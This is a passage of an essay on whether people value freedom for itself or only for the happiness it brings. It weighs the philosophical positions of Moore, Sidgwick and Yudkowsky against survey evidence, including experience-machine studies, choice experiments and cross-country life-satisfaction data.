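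The dispute is partly about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some philosophers prefer to say that a part gains value when it joins a whole. On the third view, they could say that freedom is worth 0 in a life without happiness and 3 in a happy one. Moore would assign the extra 3 to the combination. The totals are the same, so no comparison of outcomes could show who is right. A happiness maximizer that abolished freedom would destroy the same amount of value either way.

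Critics doubt that organic wholes exist. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, discusses the claim that a life of varied days is better than one that repeats the same day, even if every day in both is equally good. Critics reply that variety seems valuable only because it prevents boredom. They could say the same about freedom, which prevents boredom and frustration. But if both groups of people really are equally happy, this can't justify preferring freedom. It can only suggest that the person judging has failed to imagine them as equally happy.

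Another way to avoid organic wholes is to deny that the mere fact that someone is pleased has a definite value. We first need to know what they are pleased about, since pleasure in another's suffering may be bad. Similarly, we might not be able to say how good a resident's happiness is until we know whether they are living a life of their own choosing. This view still lets us add up the values of an outcome's parts, but it gives up the reduction, because the amount of happiness no longer determines how good the outcome is.

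### A pill for the joy of discovery

Yudkowsky once heard the futurist Greg Stock predict that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace real discovery. Yudkowsky told him that such pills were probably possible but he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much more fun that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that might be true, and said he would therefore make sure never to take them. Each was surprised by the other's attitude.

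Stock had already searched for a better strategy and come up with a pill that would give scientists more joy than discovery does. If discovery matters only for its joy, the pill is a better way to get what scientists want. Yudkowsky accepted this reasoning but still rejected replacing discovery with the pill, so discovery must matter to him for more than its joy.

Yudkowsky thinks that "full value" requires both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it. He considers a screensaver that produces beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever sees them, and decides that he wouldn't value it. Sidgwick would have agreed, but Moore would not have in 1903, when he imagined two worlds that nobody could ever see, one beautiful and the other a heap of filth, and thought the beautiful one was still better. Moore later came to think that everything good involves consciousness.

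That makes joyful discovery an organic whole, although he doesn't use the term. It also complicates his conclusion that he has many terminal values, including science and freedom, and that none reduces to anything else. The pill example shows that joy isn't enough for him, but it doesn't show that discovery is good without joy. He may have a single value, enjoying a real discovery, rather than separate values for joy and discovery.

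To find out whether someone values discovery as a separate good, we could ask them about a computer that proves a theorem nobody will ever read or use. If they see no value in this, they don't. A new cure would be a poor example because it helps patients whether or not anyone enjoyed finding it. Having one value instead of two wouldn't make an AI designer's job any easier, because the designer would still have to specify what counts as a discovery, what counts as joy and how the two must be connected.

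People can also refuse the pill without valuing discovery. One reader of the essay doubted that the pill would work, because the person's mind would look for the achievement and find nothing. If so, the search hasn't found a C. Another reader said that using chemicals to change one's thoughts was a kind of suicide. That reader worries about remaining the same person, and might not mind losing science if the joy came from somewhere else.

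Refusing the pill also doesn't commit anyone to more than one final value. Some philosophers think a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Heathwood points out that this view can explain what is wrong with a life of pleasant illusions, such as the one offered by Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine". A scientist who wants to make discoveries doesn't get what they want by merely feeling as if they had made them. On this view, freedom matters only because people want it. But that is another reduction we can test with another search, since an optimizer might find it easier to change what people want than to give them freedom.

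### Accepting the outcome

A hedonist can accept C and say that if the residents would be happier with electrodes in their brains, their lives would be better, however strange this sounds. Moore thinks this view is self-evidently wrong, but he admits that he can't refute someone who understands its consequences and still holds it. Sidgwick reflected on the question and came to the opposite conclusion from Moore.

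The reply is consistent, but it commits the hedonist to accepting electrodes for even the smallest gain in happiness, whereas someone who values freedom might accept them only for an enormous one. The hedonist also must not care whether a puppet master secretly runs people's lives, as long as everyone feels the same. Asking about these cases is a good way to find out whether someone has really accepted the outcome.

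It also weakens Sidgwick's argument, which used common sense as evidence for hedonism. If most people reject C even after careful thought, a hedonist who dismisses their judgment can't also cite the common-sense view that freedom is good because it makes people happy, without some reason to trust common sense in one case and not the other.

Sidgwick's best independent reason for accepting the outcome is that hedonism offers a common standard. People have to decide how much happiness to give up for truth or freedom, and he could find no other systematic way to decide. The person in the earlier example who counted each unit of freedom as worth five units of happiness can make such decisions, but Sidgwick would ask why the number is five. Moore dismissed this demand because he thought philosophers should not seek unity or system at the expense of truth.

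Heathwood discusses a related complaint, that a list of several final values looks arbitrary unless something explains why those items are on it. But a hedonist faces the same question about why pleasure is the only item. Simplicity is a reason to prefer hedonism if judgments about particular cases are evenly balanced, but it is a weak reason to overrule a clear judgment that two equally happy lives differ in value.

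### Explaining the resistance as a habit

A hedonist can also try to show that we would resist C even if only happiness mattered. Throughout history, people who lost their freedom usually suffered as a result. According to Heathwood, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart suggested that people often mistake very reliable means for ends, and Roger Crisp argued that believing that certain things are good in themselves may have been useful, for example by helping our ancestors survive, even if the belief is false. Mill's account of money describes how such a mistake could develop in a single lifetime. He also wrote that being the result of habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good".

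Sidgwick adds that this attachment may be useful, because people tend to be happier when they care about things other than happiness. Even a hedonist therefore has reason to encourage people to love freedom, truth and beauty for their own sake. People brought up this way would recoil from a happy life without freedom.

This is a good reply because it makes resistance much weaker evidence. Suppose that 95 per cent of people would resist C if freedom mattered for itself, and 90 per cent would resist it out of habit if only happiness mattered. Someone who began with even odds and learned that a randomly chosen person resisted should raise the probability that freedom matters for itself from 50 to only about 51 per cent.

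But explaining why people believe something doesn't show that the belief is false. Evolution presumably made people like pleasure for much the same reason it made them dislike captivity. Heathwood warns that arguments of this kind may discredit every judgment about value, including the judgment that pleasure is good. A hedonist can answer that we know pleasure is good directly, by feeling it, without relying on an inherited opinion. That may be true, but Moore never set out to dispute that pleasure is good, and the hedonist also needs to show that nothing else is.

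If the attachment to freedom is only a habit, we might expect it to weaken once people understand that freedom no longer serves happiness in a particular case. The shopper in Yudkowsky's example put the car keys back as soon as there was no chocolate to buy. But Sidgwick's man who chooses poverty knows from the start that servitude would be more comfortable, and he still refuses it. This counts somewhat against the habit explanation, but not decisively. Mill points out that people can keep pursuing something from habit after they stop desiring it, and a lifelong habit may not disappear during a thought experiment.

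The hedonist's explanation also has to account for reliable means to happiness that people don't mistake for ends. People have always needed sleep to feel well. Yet if a harmless pill left everyone just as rested and happy without sleep, probably few would think the world had lost something valuable in itself. If many of the same people would object to a pill that left everyone just as happy without freedom, the hedonist needs to explain why long experience created an illusion about freedom but not about sleep.

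## Do people value freedom beyond the happiness they expect from it?

Sidgwick predicted that people would stop caring about freedom if they were certain it did not contribute to happiness, but he asked only himself and his readers. Philosophers and economists have since asked thousands of people related questions. Few of these questions mention freedom, so the answers are better evidence about whether people want anything besides happiness than about whether they want freedom for its own sake.

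### The experience machine

The best-known of these questions comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked in 1974 whether people would plug into a machine for life if it could give them any experiences they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought they would refuse, and concluded that people care about more than their experiences.

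People in the machine might feel free, but they would make no real decisions. They would also lose real friends, achievements and knowledge, so refusing the machine doesn't show that someone values freedom in particular. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) divides the argument into two steps: most reasonable people prefer reality, and the best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake. Critics can reply that fewer people prefer reality when the question is fair, or that the people who prefer it have some other reason.

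Status quo bias, a tendency to prefer a situation because it is the current one, may be one reason people refuse to enter an experience machine. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along, and whether they wanted to unplug (Weijers 2018, *Experience Machine Experiments*). One group was told they would wake up in a maximum security prison, another was told they would wake up as multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and a third was told nothing about their real lives. Many students preferred to stay in the machine, which suggests that people who refuse to enter it may not want to leave the life they know. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that they may also dislike the risk.

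Hedonism doesn't explain all of these answers either. The artist's life offers better experiences as well as real ones, so someone who cared only about pleasure should unplug as readily as someone who cared about reality. Students who stayed may have been biased, or may not have wanted to lose the people they knew in the machine. Each group also had only 24 students, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points for a group that splits evenly.

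Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias step by step. Rewriting Nozick's scenario to leave out distractions shifted the answers by 16 percentage points. Asking people to decide for a stranger and making neither option the status quo each shifted them by another 12 points. Weijers concluded that the final version gave no strong evidence for or against the view that only mental states matter to well-being. But people may use different standards for strangers, since someone who would refuse the machine for themselves might still hesitate to deny another person so much pleasure.

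In 2018 Weijers reported two surveys that asked people whether they themselves should enter the machine. They were to imagine that they had already tried it and found life in it "vastly more enjoyable", with no health problems, and that they had still felt as if they were making their own decisions. Weijers asked them to assume that the machine always worked, ignore the effects on other people, and say what would be best for themselves. Of 140 Americans, 58 per cent said they should refuse. Another 101 people were also to imagine that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and could never contact them again. Only 32 per cent of them said they should refuse.

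Some people therefore still refuse the machine after attempts to reduce the bias, but how many depends heavily on what else they would lose. The second survey described a real life that was lonelier, and probably less happy, so the extra people who accepted the machine may have wanted either company or happiness.

Weijers thought that the 42 per cent who accepted in the first survey weakened the experience machine argument against hedonism. But someone who values real choices might still give them up for an enormous gain in enjoyment, so refusals are more informative than acceptances, as long as people believed the scenario as described.

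Some people may not have believed it. In the first survey, each extra point of interest in virtual reality, on a seven-point scale, was associated with 37 per cent lower odds of refusing. Weijers warns that he examined many personal traits without correcting for the number of comparisons, so the association could be due to chance. If it is real, some people may have refused because they disliked or distrusted the technology.

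The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses the objection that philosophers are experts whose judgments deserve more trust than those of survey participants. Philosophers have practice in accepting the terms of an unlikely story, but many learned about the machine as a refutation of hedonism, which could influence their answers.

### Choosing a less happy option

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, the economists Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked about more ordinary decisions. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, 1,066 people in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, and 633 students at Cornell University. One question offered a choice between a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and a job that paid $140,000 but allowed only 6 hours. People said which job they would choose and,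 in most versions of the survey, which would make them happier.

The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time across all the scenarios. When they differed, it was usually in a consistent direction. In the national sample, 7 per cent thought they would be happier with more sleep but would take the better-paid job, while only 1 per cent did the opposite. The gap was much larger when students chose between following their interests and a more practical career. Of the students who expected one option to make them happier, 35 per cent chose the practical career although they expected to be happier following their interests, and 3 per cent did the reverse.

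The 83 per cent agreement is weaker support for the reduction than it looks. *Would you choose to be happy?* (Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos, 2017) gives the analogy of asking people which of two lives they would choose and which would make them smile more. Most would probably name the same life twice, but this may be because they expect to smile when they get what they want, not because they live in order to smile. Similarly, someone who wants freedom for its own sake may expect to be happier with it.

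The disagreements are more informative, provided they aren't mistakes. Only 7 per cent of the students said any such disagreement in their answers was a mistake, though 23 per cent thought they might regret one. Some people might also choose against their happiness through weakness of will. Benjamin and colleagues therefore asked what people would *want* themselves to choose, and their main conclusions held with those answers instead. Asking the same person about both choice and happiness may have exaggerated the gap between the two. When different people answered each question, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points.

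The students also rated the options on 11 other aspects of life, including control over their lives. The researchers then estimated how strongly each aspect influenced choices when expected happiness and the other aspects stayed the same. The table gives the largest effects. Each number is how far choices shift toward an option, on a six-point scale, when the option's rating on that aspect rises by one point.

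| Aspect of life | Shift toward the option |
|---|---|
| Own happiness | 0.46 |
| Sense of purpose | 0.12 |
| Control over one's life | 0.08 |
| Family's happiness | 0.08 |
| Social status | 0.06 |

Control therefore influenced choices even when expected happiness didn't change, and the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. But one point of happiness mattered as much as nearly six points of control. Correcting for errors in the ratings increased both effects but hardly changed their ratio. Control had a clear effect in only three of the ten scenarios, perhaps because students didn't have to give up much control in any of the ten.

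The ratings are evidence against a hedonist's possible reply that the students were thinking of happiness later in life. About a third of the students rated only how happy they would feel in the few minutes after choosing, while the rest rated happiness with life as a whole. If distant happiness explained the gap between ratings and choices, the ratings of life as a whole should have predicted choices much better, but both kinds predicted them about equally well. Some students did, however, explain their choices by weighing short-lived happiness against long-term goals such as a career.

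Some students answered that neither option would make them happier. This comes close to the most informative comparison, in which happiness is equal. If these students cared only about happiness, they should have split about evenly between the options, but their choices resembled those of the other students. This suggests that something else mattered to them, though "no difference" may sometimes have meant "I don't know".

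In a pilot question, the researchers tested freedom more directly. The average reported well-being of American women had fallen since the 1970s, while their political and economic freedoms had expanded. The researchers asked students whether they would choose a world with or without these expanded freedoms, and which world would make them happier. Among students who chose the world they expected to make them less happy, significantly more chose the one with the freedoms than the one without.

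Of all the survey results, this one best fits the view that people value freedom for itself, but it has other explanations. Students may have wanted to give a respectable answer. They may also have cared about justice between men and women, or about the happiness of women in general. A hedonist who thinks everyone's happiness counts can consistently choose a world that makes them personally less happy.

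### Weighing freedom against other goods

Researchers can include freedom among the things people choose between, rather than infer its importance from choices between jobs. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between bundles of improvements to their lives. According to Adler and colleagues, the study covered 136 aspects of well-being, and the two options in each choice differed on two to six of them. For example, one option might offer slightly more of one aspect, and the other much more of another.

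The researchers used these choices to estimate each aspect's marginal utility, which is how much a small improvement in it adds to an option's appeal. Freedom scored high, along with family, health, security, moral values, happiness and life satisfaction. But when the options described freedom and not happiness, people could assume that more freedom would make them happier. Part of freedom's high score may therefore reflect the happiness people expected from it.

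More data of the same kind wouldn't remove this difficulty. For *What Do People Want?* (2025), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues collected more than a million choices over 126 aspects from 3,358 people. Having so many choices makes the estimates more precise, but we would still need to know what people assumed about any aspect a choice left out.

Adler and colleagues dealt with this by asking nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to compare pairs of lives, and telling them how happy they would be in each. In one life, for example, you feel satisfied but don't have enough money to get by, and in the other you have enough money but don't feel satisfied. Other pairs replaced satisfaction with happiness or a sense that life is worthwhile, and money with health, family, career or education.

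About 60 per cent of the answers favoured the life with more happiness, satisfaction or sense of worth, but the result depended greatly on the alternative. Among British participants, 77 per cent chose life satisfaction over career success, but only 31 per cent chose it over good health. When the descriptions were short, more people consistently chose happiness over the five other goods than consistently chose satisfaction or worth, but most still chose against happiness at least once. When the descriptions were longer, about 25 per cent of people in Britain and 30 per cent in the United States always chose happiness.

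This is good evidence that most people don't treat their own happiness as the only thing worth having. Freedom was not one of the five alternatives, so the result isn't evidence about freedom. People may also have doubted the descriptions, for example by expecting good health to make them happy eventually, whatever the survey said. When a separate group rated the longer descriptions, usually fewer than 20 per cent found any given life unlikely, but people can find such a life possible without fully imagining it when they choose.

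People also tend to choose what they already have. Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Better the devil you know*, asked 4,000 people to trade happiness against physical health. Happier people were more likely to choose happy lives, and healthier people were more likely to choose healthy ones. They may better understand the kind of life they have, or they may have built their lives around what they value most. But status quo bias could produce the same pattern, and it could also explain why people who have always been free prefer freedom.

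Evidence from real decisions is also mixed. Adler and colleagues describe a study of how American medical graduates ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train, a choice with large consequences for their careers. Features of the hospitals had quite different weights in predicting the graduates' rankings than in predicting how happy they expected to be. But Fleurbaey and Schwandt asked Americans to think of feasible changes that would raise their own well-being scores, and concluded that about 90 per cent try to maximize those scores. The two findings are compatible if happiness conflicts with people's other aims in some important decisions but rarely in everyday life.

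### Freedom and life satisfaction across countries

Defenders of the reduction can point out that people with more freedom tend to be more satisfied with their lives. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026) measured this link in 155 countries with surveys from 2005 to 2025, and reported the results in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report. Participants rated their lives from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best) and said whether they were satisfied with their freedom to choose what to do with their lives.

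The researchers compared national averages while allowing for income, health, social support, generosity and corruption. Where the share of people satisfied with their freedom was 10 percentage points higher, the average rating was about 0.15 points higher. If freedom caused all of this difference, a country where the share fell from 90 to 60 per cent would, by the same estimates, have to become nearly five times as rich to keep its old rating. A government that cared only about life satisfaction, and had only ordinary policies available, would then have good reason to protect freedom.

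But freedom may not fully explain the link. Satisfied people may feel freer, or something else may make people both freer and more satisfied. Cheerful people might also give positive answers to both questions. To check this last possibility, Helliwell and colleagues randomly split each country's participants into two groups and used one group's answers to predict the other's ratings. The estimated links changed by less than 6 per cent, so individual cheerfulness is an unlikely explanation, but the test doesn't rule out national differences in how people answer surveys.

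A life rating is also not quite what a hedonist means by happiness. It is a judgment about a whole life, and people who value freedom for itself may count their freedom when they make it. The researchers also have data on emotions, such as whether people laughed or worried a lot the previous day. When they took these into account, the estimated link between freedom and life ratings fell by about half, from 1.55 to 0.73 points for a change from nobody being satisfied with their freedom to everyone being satisfied.

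Pleasant emotions therefore seem to explain much of the link, as a hedonist would expect. The rest might exist because people count freedom itself as part of a good life, or because a few yes-or-no questions about one day miss much of what people feel. If better measures of feeling made the remaining link disappear, that would be some evidence that people judge their lives by feelings alone.

Even a perfect correlation between freedom and happiness could not show whether people value freedom only as a means to happiness, because people who value it for itself would expect the same figures. Moore made this argument against Sidgwick. The data also come from countries where people pursue happiness by familiar means, so the trend may not hold if people got happiness from a drug or an electrode that no country has tried.

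### What a hypothetical choice can reveal

Someone who knowingly chooses the less happy of two lives wants something besides their own happiness, but they may not want it for its own sake. They might want control over their life, for example, in order to protect their family or finish their work. To find out, we would have to ask whether they would still choose control if those other aims were equally secure without it.

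People may also choose freedom as insurance. Suppose a survey describes two care homes, one where the staff decide everything and residents get 10 units of happiness, and one where the residents decide and get 9. Someone who thinks the first home has a 20 per cent chance of failing and leaving them with no happiness expects only 8 units from it, so they would choose the second even if they cared only about happiness. Asking them which home they expect to be happier in would reveal this, which is an advantage of the method Benjamin and colleagues used in 2012.

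The act of choosing can affect people's answers. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky found in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* that, in standard experiments on how people treat one another, people's preferences depended on which options were available. Choices were therefore a misleading measure of how well off people were, but reported happiness and satisfaction weren't sufficient measures either. Similarly, a student might feel guilty about choosing a world without women's freedoms, yet not think that world worse if nobody had chosen it. Adler and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also asking which of two lives was better, and the answers differed from people's choices by only a few percentage points.

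Surveys also can't rule out the hedonist's explanation that people love freedom out of habit, because a habit could produce the same answers. But the claim that people value freedom only for the happiness it brings is partly about what they care about now, however they came to care about it. A habit of wanting freedom even when it brings no happiness would count against that claim, though it wouldn't show that hedonists are wrong about what is worth wanting.

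Researchers could create the most useful question by slightly changing the pairs of lives that Adler and colleagues wrote. Both people would be equally happy, but one would make their own decisions while a hidden puppet master made the other's, as in Yudkowsky's example. A clear preference for the first life would be better evidence that people value freedom for itself than any of these studies provides.
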